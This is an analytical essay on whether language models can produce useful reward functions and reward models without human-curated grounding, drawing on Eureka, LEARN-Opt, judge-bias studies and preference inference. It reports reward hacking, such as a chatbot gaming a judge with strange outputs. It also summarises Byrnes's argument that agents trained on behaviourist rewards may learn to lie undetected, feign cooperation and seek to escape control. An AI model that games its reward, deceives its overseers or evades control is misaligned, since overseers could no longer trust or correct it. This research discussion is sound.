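# Can Large Language Models Generate Useful Reward Models Without Human-Curated Grounding?

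## Rewards, reward models and where human judgement enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. For a long time people supplied the reward, by writing a formula or by labelling examples of good and bad behaviour. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can now supply it too, by writing reward code, grading the outputs of other systems, or producing labels from which a separate grader can learn. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides rewards by source into human-provided and AI-generated. The two categories are not fully separate, because the models behind AI-generated rewards learned from internet-scale human-generated data, as the paper notes. Much of the dispute over AI-generated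 rewards concerns how much human judgement remains in them, and where.

### Rewards as code and rewards as models

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, such as the position of a robot's joints or the prompt that a user has typed. Its policy $\pi$, a rule that turns states into actions, picks an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number $R(s,a)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

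$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A language model that answers a single question is the shortest case: the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is one reward. A common method for this case, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nothing in this machinery fixes where $R$ comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, called the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", so long as the rewards stay within bounds.

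A reward function can be a few lines of code. For the walker, a simulated two-legged body in a standard benchmark, researchers wrote a reward that adds points for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort. Such a reward is easy to read and takes almost no compute, but someone has to choose the terms and their weights, and it is easy to choose badly. A simpler reward, which researchers call "sparse", gives 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. It avoids that choice, but the system receives no signal until it first succeeds, which may never happen on a hard task.

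Nobody knows how to write code of this kind for "a helpful answer". Here developers use a learned reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the canonical recipe one that starts from comparisons: for each prompt $x$, a judge sees two answers and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into a probability that the judge picks the first,

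$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts the network until the choices in the data are as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B three times in four, and B to C three times in four. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices differ by $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ for each pair, since $\sigma(1.1)\approx 0.75$. A therefore scores about 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that raters would prefer A to C nine times in ten, although they never compared the two. This prediction could be wrong if, for example, A is more accurate than B but B is only more polite than C, because raters may not add up accuracy and politeness in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on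 the theory of deep learning, recommends treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems right.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 give the same predictions as 102.2, 101.1 and 100. Group-based training subtracts the average score for each prompt, so the extra 100 cancels there too. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but the spacing between scores also matters when an action has uncertain results and training averages over them.

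The formula also works for any judge, and the fitting procedure stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers (procedures that check an output, such as a test suite) as possible sources of labels. Replacing the human labeller is therefore technically trivial, but the fitted network looks much the same from the outside whether the labelling was careful or careless.

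*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls a score fitted to comparisons discriminative and describes two other designs. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement, and an implicit reward comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to answers. An ordinary chatbot instructed to grade an essay from 1 to 10 is therefore already a reward model, and it needs no new labels.

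### The reward design problem

How can anyone tell that one reward is better than another? Singh and colleagues proposed a definition. Take a distribution $P$ of worlds, a space $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, a learning agent $A$, and a fitness function $F$ that turns the whole history $h$ of an agent's life into a number. Give the agent a candidate reward $r$, let it learn in a world $E$, and compute $F$ on what happened. A longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the best reward as

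$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

The agent learns only from $r$. A person or program then uses $F$ to decide which $r$ to keep. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) follows this scheme with candidate rewards written by GPT-4, and takes $F$ from the benchmarks.

Agents trained directly on $F$ can score lower on it than agents trained on a different reward, as an experiment in the longer paper shows. The world is a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it, and once it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. $F$ counts worms eaten in 10,000 steps. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged 1.09 worms because they got stuck, while agents that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward in the search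 gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not taken recently, and agents trained on it averaged 408.7.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes this advantage to the agent's limits. In a version of the corridors where the agent can see the worm from anywhere and plan eight steps ahead, rewarding only eating is already optimal. On this account, a good reward depends on the learner as well as the goal.

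In an experiment from the earlier, 2009 paper, food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. $F$ counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based only on food included a penalty for thirst, even though $F$ does not measure thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value did better than no penalty. Some other reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents stayed hydrated but ate too seldom.

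Those agents are a small example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designer meant it to measure. They scored well on their own reward, so an experimenter who looked only at that reward would have seen nothing wrong. $F$ revealed the failure. Much of the worry about rewards without human grounding is that success and hacking can produce the same rising reward curve if nothing outside the reward checks the policy.

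However, $F$ need not come from a person. Singh and colleagues introduce it as the counterpart of an animal's reproductive success, and their definition doesn't specify a search process. In nature, animals whose rewards led them to food and mates left more offspring, without anyone comparing candidate rewards. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce this selection through simulated birth and death. Too much food stopped rewards from evolving, presumably because agents could then survive with almost any reward.

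Selection without human judgement is possible in principle, but it is less clear that the experiments achieve it. Singh and colleagues wrote their own fitness functions, and whoever builds a simulated world decides how much food it contains. Evolution also selects for producing offspring, which is a goal hardly anyone has for a robot or a chatbot.

### Where people come in

The fitness function is one of eight places listed in the table where human judgement can shape a reward. In the table, a base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is the later stage in which developers turn it into an assistant, often using human preferences.

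| Point of entry | What people decide there | What can take their place |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Which facts, opinions and manners a model learns to find likely | Machine-written text, from a model that itself learned from human text |
| The judge's earlier post-training | How the judge grades in general, through labels for other tasks | A base model without post-training, or a checking program |
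| The task description | What the policy should do at all | Tasks that a model proposes |
| Rubrics or principles | Which qualities of an output count, and how much | Criteria that a model writes |
| Preference labels | Which of two particular outputs is better | Verdicts from a language model or a verifier |
| The fitness function | Which finished policies are good, and so which reward survives | A trained reward model, or survival in a simulation |
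| The choice among runs | Which candidate reward, repeat run or saved stage of training to keep | A fixed rule applied to a machine-made score |
| The final evaluation | Whether the result is a success | A proof checker, or another test that needs no judge |

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on different base models, including Llama and Gemma, and reports systematic differences in the values their scores favour. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases, controlling for the source and quantity of the data. Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Some human values evidently reach a reward model through pretraining text, without any labels, but nobody picked those values for the task, and a different base model would have brought in different ones.

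Removing human judgement from one stage of training often leaves it in others. In Constitutional AI, the 2022 work that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model labelled which replies were less harmful. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) recounts that the model based these labels on a list of principles written by people. According to Zhong and colleagues, the reward model learned from a mixture of these labels and human labels for helpfulness. The term "AI feedback" fairly describes what was new in the system, but it covers only some of the inputs.

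Fitness functions can look more objective than they are. In computer-use tasks, where the policy operates a graphical interface, the check for success is typically a script that somebody wrote. *RLAnything* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on step-by-step scores from an optimised reward model outperformed one trained on the scripts' results. This challenges the view that human-written checks are necessary, but it does not settle the matter, because people may still have shaped what the reward model learned from and the test that showed the improvement.

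"Without human-curated grounding" can mean several things. The weakest reading requires only that nobody labelled outputs for this particular task. A commercial chatbot that compares two summaries meets this condition, however many human preferences went into its post-training. A stricter reading also rules out human-written rubrics and fitness functions, so people contribute only a description of the task. A still stricter reading excludes any judge that learned its grading from human preferences, which leaves base models, the policy's own probabilities, and programs that check outputs. The strictest reading rules out all human selection. Probably no experiment with a language model could meet that condition, since people pick the training text and decide which results to publish.

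Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, divide a similar range into five levels. At L0, a person provides an answer or judgement for every training example. At L1, a reusable grader applies human criteria to many examples. At L2, rewards come mainly from other evidence, such as the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, stored reference texts, or the outcome of running something. At L3, the tasks and environments also change and grow during training. At L4, policy, rewards and tasks all develop together, while people set the aims and audit the results. Yang and colleagues note that even L4 may still depend on objectives, data or tools that came from people. They add that automatic scoring does not prove independence from human judgement. If an expert wrote a reference answer for each problem, a program that matches answers to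 those references still depends on that expert every time.

The reading most worth debating is an intermediate one, in which people may write the pretraining text and specify the task, but may not use human labels, human-written scores or human-trained reward models to choose among the candidate rewards. Commercial chatbots used as judges are hard to classify under this reading because their post-training may already have introduced human preferences.

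A human-made benchmark used for final evaluation can influence the policy even when the reward is machine-made. It has no influence if researchers stop training at a point they fixed in advance and only then run the benchmark. But if they train ten times and publish the run with the best benchmark score, they have used the benchmark as a human-grounded fitness function, even though their description of the reward might be identical in both cases.

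### Two senses of "useful"

A reward can be useful because training on it raises performance on some outside measure, or because it tracks what people want. Sorg and colleagues separate the designer's goals from the reward that the agent receives, and the corridor experiment shows how much the two can differ. The designer wanted the agent to eat worms. When the reward was for eating worms, which matched that goal exactly, the agent ate about one per lifetime. It ate about 409 when the reward was mostly for novelty, a poor match for the goal.

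For language models, the gap between the senses varies with the task. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, the answer key is an outside measure, and people mostly want the right answer. A letter of condolence can only be measured by somebody's judgement, so a reward that raises a score on such letters may not be one that any reader would endorse. Success on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of success on such letters.

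The question is whether language models can produce rewards good enough to train on, in either sense, without anything grounded in human judgement to select among them. One answer is no, because models that grade one another can share mistakes that none of them will catch, so a curator with some tie to human judgement has to throw out the bad rewards. The opposing answer is that pretraining already supplies enough human judgement, or that running code and checking proofs can select the rewards instead.

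## The argument that machine-made rewards need a human-grounded curator

A curator is whatever selects, filters or corrects candidate rewards before anyone trains on them. The case for giving that job to people, or to something that learned from people, has four premises:

1. A language model produces candidate rewards of mixed quality.
2. Telling the good candidates from the bad ones requires a standard.
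3. The same model cannot supply that standard without repeating its own errors.
4. Only human judgement, given directly or through a reward model trained on it, supplies an independent standard.

If all four premises hold, machine-made rewards need a human-grounded curator. This argument is a reconstruction, since no single source seems to state all of it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) comes close to the fourth premise. It reviews the usual ways of building rewards and finds that all of them ultimately depend on human-labelled data or on language models that simulate it. That finding covers existing methods, and a new one could be an exception. In the nearest forum statement, which is more tentative, a contributor to *Absolute Zero*, a discussion of a model that sets and solves its own coding tasks, wrote that we don't know where human feedback is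 necessary to keep an AI's developing values tied to human preferences.

Some developers already do what the argument recommends. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, use reinforcement learning to turn an opaque reward model into rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria that a person can read. The reward model learned from human preference judgements, and it is the standard that the machine-written rubrics have to match.

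### How much a check removes

The first premise is hard to dispute at present. The second is nearly true by definition, although the standard need not be anyone's opinion. In the previous section's evolutionary simulations, the standard was survival. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises, and some arithmetic shows why it matters.

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate rewards and 40 are flawed. A check passes 95% of the sound ones, so 57 of the 60 get through. It catches 80% of the flawed ones, so 8 get through. Of the 65 that pass, about 12% are flawed. Now take a check that shares the generator's blind spots. It passes sound candidates at the same rate but catches only 30% of the flaws, so 28 flawed candidates get through and about 33% of those that pass are flawed. In general, if a share $f$ of the candidates is flawed, and the check passes a share $s$ of the sound ones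 and catches a share $c$ of the flawed ones, the flawed share among those that pass is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+(1-f)s}.$$

Even the poor check lowers the flawed share from 40% to 33%. It would be useless only if it passed sound and flawed candidates at the same rate, which here means catching just 5% of the flaws.

Suppose the candidates that pass the good check go through a second check that also catches 80% of flaws. If the second check's misses are unrelated to those of the first, the flawed share drops from 12% to about 3%. If it misses exactly the same flaws, all 8 flawed candidates pass again and the share stays at 12%.

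The quality of the generator matters too. If only 10 of the 100 candidates were flawed, fewer than 8% of those that passed the poor check would be flawed, a smaller share than the good check leaves in the original pool. Better models could therefore weaken the case for a curator even if curation did not improve. But this calculation treats every flaw as equally harmful, which understates the risk, because reinforcement learning tends to find whichever flaw yields the most reward.

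It also assumes that the catch rates are known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes language-model judges by such rates, lets them vary between kinds of output, and builds them into its estimates instead of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth. But measuring how many flaws a judge catches requires examples already known to be flawed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the required number of ground-truth labels by more than half. The theorem is about evaluating models, not training them, and the labels could come from an answer key. It therefore supports the need for a standard but leaves open who or what has to provide it.

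### Whether a model repeats its own errors

A model can remove some of its own errors by judging each case several times and taking the majority verdict. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is wrong only about 10% of the time. If the model misjudges the same 20% of cases on every attempt, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The third premise is about errors that repeat in this way.

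*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a rough measure of this error. The researchers showed a small language-model judge pairs of arguments in both orders. When the judge picked the same argument both times, it agreed with the crowd of human raters on 78.5% of pairs. In the remaining fifth or so, it consistently picked the argument that people had rated lower. A judge with nearly eight times as many parameters was about as accurate. Some of these disagreements are surely close calls, because both judges matched the raters least often where the raters' preference was weakest.

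*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked for a more specific blind spot, a judge's preference for answers from its own model or model family. The researchers measured how much more a judge favoured these answers than human labellers did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges, because the answers might have some quality that all such judges overrate. The remainder was positive for most pairs of judge and generator, as expected if the third premise is true. However, both studies use human judgement as the standard, so neither can show that it is the only one available.

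An uncorrected judge can also fail badly once a policy trains against it. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a chatbot to talk like a person by rewarding it whenever a language-model judge took its sentences for human writing. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange outputs that fooled the judge. In IBM's *Who watches the AI watchers?*, the researcher Kush Varshney compares self-evaluation to a microphone held near its own loudspeaker, where any noise grows. This is only an analogy, but it fits the *Echo-N1* result.

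*Echo-N1* responded by training its own judge to tell human from machine writing. Because it is already known whether a person wrote each sentence, the labels require some human writing but no one's opinion about which sentence is better.

The word "cannot" in the third premise is therefore too strong. A model can catch some of its own mistakes, and on many tasks checking an answer is easier than producing it. But a model can't be relied on to catch the mistakes it makes every time. In the arithmetic above, the 80% check had an advantage only because it didn't share the generator's blind spots, and nothing in the calculation required the checker to be a person. A second model would serve as well if its errors were different enough, which would have to be measured. Whether an independent checker must also be human depends on what happens when the check itself has to be checked.

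### What curates the curator?

A curator is also a scoring procedure, and it may be wrong. If candidate rewards need a curator because they may be wrong, the curator seems to need one too, and so on without end. In practice, the chain stops at human judgment, real-world outcomes, or a fixed formal check.

Stopping at the world means basing the reward on what happens. A simulated robot stays upright or falls, and a program runs or crashes, whatever any judge thinks. A formal check, such as a proof checker, uses fixed rules to accept or reject each step. Both can be wrong, because simulators have bugs and somebody may have misstated the theorem. But their errors don't come from the generator's training, so they are independent in the way the arithmetic requires. Neither can establish whether staying upright or proving that theorem was worth rewarding.

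Human curators are often less reliable than simulators or proof checkers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), called the reward model used for chatbots "just a vibe check" because it rewards answers that human raters seem to like, rather than answers that solve the problem. Sodhi and colleagues warn that reward models can pick up quirks in the labelling and favour flattery. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. A reward model trained on human labels may also not be fully independent of the generator if both were trained from the same base model.

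The argument for requiring human judges has to rest on their authority, because people are not especially accurate. If a reward is meant to track what people want, and people who have thought carefully about an output reject it, then the reward was wrong about that output, and no further fact could prove them mistaken. A mathematician's opinion of a proof doesn't have that authority. The fourth premise conflates independence with authority, and it is much more plausible for condolence letters than for mathematics.

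*S2J* (2025) relies on different grounding for different tasks. It trains a judge through what the paper calls a self-evolving process. Its training data include mathematics and factual questions, which have answers to match. For subjective tasks, it uses labels on which several human annotators agreed, and adds a separate reward model. The term "self-evolving" is accurate in that no stronger model taught the judge, but the process still depends on human grounding.

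### Can behaviour alone reveal what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out people's preferences from what they do, by inferring a reward function that would explain their behaviour. If authority is the issue, this method might respect it without asking anyone for labels, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the inference fails without extra assumptions.

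A person can be modeled as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns those wants into a policy. Suppose an observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer then looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi$.

There are far too many. Take someone who drinks coffee every morning although tea is available. She may want coffee and choose well, or want tea and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing at all and act from habit. To make the second possibility precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It follows at once that

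$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi,$$

so a person who wants $R$ and a person who wants its exact opposite can behave identically. In fact every reward function fits the behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

An assistant that guesses the wrong reward function can perform badly. Regret is the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under at least one candidate reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

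When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explanations that pair a reward with a way of acting on it, and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. They find that a program that picks the lowest-scoring action is about as long as one that picks the highest, so choosing the shortest can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite. They also argue that reasonable pairs need longer programs than absurd ones, such as pure habit, because a reasonable pair has to record how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

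This last step is less secure. They present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and the same reasoning may also count against simplicity in physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics. The reversal of wants is harder to dismiss. As Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, two physical theories that make identical predictions are equally good for predicting. But a helpful assistant would do opposite things depending on which of two sets of preferences it served, even if both predicted the same behavior.

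A language model's training text includes descriptions of people drinking coffee, as well as statements by people that they love coffee or are trying to give it up. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies to these statements, because saying something is also behaviour, and a speaker could in principle want the opposite of everything she says. Treating her words as evidence of her wants requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption, and hold that it cannot be deduced from observation alone.

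But people do share such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann say this is why we often agree about who is being irrational. People also express these assumptions in writing. Advice columns, apologies and complaints about impulse purchases all distinguish what somebody wanted from what they did, so a model that predicts such text well has presumably learned a good deal about how people make that distinction. The theorem rules out inferring values from behaviour without human assumptions, but it leaves open the possibility of getting a usable reward, without labels for the task, from a model that absorbed those assumptions during pretraining.

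Someone still has to choose how to use what the model absorbed. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out which preferences to satisfy. A good predictor can produce the verdict of a generous reader or a spiteful one, and its accuracy does not determine which verdict should be the reward. People also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

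### Eliciting the standard instead of supplying it

Critics of the curator argument can reply that pretraining has already given the model the relevant human concepts, such as honesty, helpfulness and what makes a good explanation. On this view, developers only need to elicit these concepts, that is, get the model to apply them. A curator who supplies the standard from outside would be teaching the model something it has already learned.

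Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, state the reply mathematically. They claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, and prove that this latent reward is equivalent to one learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* takes a similar view of ability in general, holding that much of it is present before post-training and that the difficulty is drawing it out reliably. If that is right, the third premise wrongly assumes that a model's first verdict is the best it can give. The model's errors might come from a clumsy prompt, and a better method might avoid them without new information from people.

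The connection with inverse reinforcement learning also raises a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such methods usually assume the observed agent acts optimally, or optimally with some noise. Applied to text, this assumption would treat what people tend to write as what they value. That may work well enough for grammar, but it works poorly for popular misconceptions, which people often write down and would not endorse if they knew better.

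*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares two reward designs that can share the same language model, training data and loss function. One is an implicit reward, computed from the model's own probabilities. The other adds a small scoring layer on top of the model's internal representations. The implicit reward tends to generalise worse, which the researchers attribute to its heavier reliance on superficial cues in the wording.

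This comparison partly supports both sides. The internal representations evidently support a better judgement than the probabilities express, as one would expect on the elicitation view. But the scoring layer had to learn from preference data, so the comparison does not show that anyone can reach the better judgement without being given labels. Methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization try to do this by searching for labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which describes the method, says that it cannot elicit a concept unless the concept is already "salient" to the pretrained model.

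Elicitation seems to me the best, though partial, answer to the curator argument because it explains where a standard could come from without task labels.

Skilful elicitation helps less with blind spots that the generator and the judge share, because a concept the model learned wrongly will be wrong in both.

### Reward design for advanced agents

The argument so far assumes that a good enough curator would recognise a good reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, doubts that anyone yet knows what a good reward would look like for a very capable agent. He is mostly concerned with systems nobody has built yet, which would learn by reinforcement roughly as he thinks the brain does. He expects the same problem in future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

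Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's externally visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all the reward functions in the literature are of this kind. If such a function penalises lying, the penalty applies only when something detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. An agent that sometimes gains from undetected lies learns that lying works when it goes undetected. Byrnes argues that a capable agent would generalise from such lessons and end up pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

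A human curator doesn't obviously help with this. People who label transcripts see only behaviour, so their labels also produce a behaviourist reward, and a lie that fools them earns a good score. Byrnes also describes an agent that gets positive feedback by kidnapping the raters' families. This is far-fetched for any present system, but it shows why adding human approval doesn't by itself make a reward safe.

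His main reason for hope is that people sometimes behave well when nobody could ever find out. He attributes this to social drives that respond to what people think as well as what they do, and suggests that an artificial reward might likewise depend on the agent's internal states. He doesn't claim to have a working design.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point using the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she wants the money or because she wants her opponent to win it. Her move is the same in both cases, but examining the algorithm that produced it could show which she wanted. This works only if the parts of the algorithm represent what they appear to represent, and someone or something would have to check that too.

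## Reward functions written as code

Simulated robotics is probably the best setting for generating rewards without a human curator. The simulator computes the position of every joint and object, so a language model can write a short program that turns these positions into a reward. Training a policy on this reward shows what behaviour the reward produces, but a person or an automated method still has to determine which behaviour counts as success.

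### How Eureka searches for a reward

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built on an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a one-sentence description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. The prompt gives general advice on writing rewards but no example for the task. GPT-4 has to return a Python function that computes a total reward and lists its components, such as forward speed and upright posture. The search then repeats five steps:

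1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each working candidate.
3. The fitness function $F$ scores the trained policies, and the candidate whose policy scores highest wins.
4. A script lists the values of the winner's reward components, and of $F$, at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues call this report "reward reflection".
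5. GPT-4 reads the winning code and the report, and writes 16 new candidates.

A run ends after five iterations and returns the best reward it found. Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so one task could involve $16\times5\times5=400$ candidate rewards, each with its own training run.

One of their examples shows what the report adds. A simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and $F$ counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's first reward had a single component, which rewarded closeness to the target. From the second entry in the report onwards, this component stayed at about 0.3, while $F$ climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. The prompt advises GPT-4 to consider rewriting or discarding a component that barely changes, so anyone who saw only the reward would have had good reason to discard this one, even though it was working. GPT-4 noted the rising success rate and kept it.

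GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a speed $v$ above 5, the penalty in its code is $e^{-10(v-5)}$, which is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The penalty almost vanishes as the object speeds up, when it should grow. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. This may have been luck, since each candidate got only one training run during the search. But because $F$ measures only how well the policy does, the search can keep a reward even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

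### What the human-written scores did

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, nine from a standard robotics benchmark and 20 that require two robotic hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. In their more detailed account, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, so the 83% they report seems to include ties.

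The Eureka paper also reports a mean normalised gain of 52%. On its scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained directly on $F$ and 1 is the score of a policy trained on the expert's reward. The paper limits each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme values, such as 11.98 for one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet.

That cabinet reward was also negatively correlated with the expert's, so moments in training that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. GPT-4 was evidently not copying the expert here. A human curator comparing the two programs might have rejected the better one, which is a reason to judge a reward by the policy it produces.

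But people decided what counted as a good policy. The benchmark designers wrote $F$ for every task, and Ma and colleagues used it to pick the winner of each iteration, provide part of the feedback, and choose which of the five runs to report. In the final test, they trained five new policies on the chosen reward and took each policy's highest $F$ among ten checkpoints saved during training. They tested the experts' rewards the same way, but each of those was a single finished program, while Eureka's had been selected through a search guided by $F$, the same score used in the test.

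Two ablations, which remove part of a system to test its contribution, support the design of the search. In one, GPT-4 wrote 32 first attempts at once, and the best of them did worse than the best reward after two ordinary iterations of 16. In the other, GPT-4 no longer received the values of the reward components, and the average normalised score on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. Both ablations still used the human-written score $F$, the first to select the best of the 32 attempts and the second as feedback to GPT-4. They therefore do not show how good GPT-4's rewards are when no human-written score is used to select among them.

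A search that uses $F$ can recover from a mistake in the task description. The official description of DoorCloseInward asks the robot to open a closed door, but the task's $F$ gives a point when the door handles are less than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the doors are shut. Rewards that make the robot open the doors will therefore score poorly on $F$. A search that used only the description would probably select them.

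$F$ is also incomplete. In the kettle task, the robot has to pour water into a bucket, but $F$ checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy could get full marks without pouring anything.

For the running humanoid, $F$ measures only progress towards a distant target, not how the running looks. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the automatic report with feedback a person wrote in everyday language. GPT-4 wrote one reward per iteration, so $F$ was not used to choose among candidates. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared a video of the resulting humanoid with one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran a bit slower. One pair of videos is weak evidence about how often $F$ and people's preferences diverge, but they diverged here even though $F$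 looks reasonable for this task.

People can also help by supplying the first reward function. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first attempts with the expert's reward and let Eureka improve it. The resulting rewards beat both the expert's reward and Eureka's unaided one on every task. In the kettle task, the success rate rose from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts generally know which quantities belong in a reward but are less good at combining them.

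The paper's most striking demonstration, a simulated hand that twirls a pen, needed another kind of human help. The researchers split the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow a set sequence of them. Policies trained in only one stage couldn't complete a single spin.

### Letting the model write the metrics

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that removes $F$ from the search. People supply a written description of the robot and a one-sentence goal. A language model writes eight candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. It then records in a table what each policy did at every step.

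The model has to create its own metrics for comparing the policies. It first reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It then writes one program that computes the metric from the table and another that ranks the candidates by it. Cardenoso and Caarls call this pair of programs an analyser. For a four-legged robot that should run forward as fast as possible, average forward speed is an obvious metric, and an analyser that uses it can replace the human-written score.

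The system builds three analysers because any one of them might use a poor metric. Each selects the candidate it rates highest, and a majority vote decides the winner. The model then receives the winner's code and measurements and writes eight variations. This continues for five iterations.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. They also wrote a metric for each task, which Eureka used as $F$ but LEARN-Opt had no access to during the search. The table gives the final rewards' scores on these metrics. Each score comes from policies trained with random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) that the search had not used. "Original" is the reward function that came with the simulator.

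| Task and metric | Original | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
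| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of time open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

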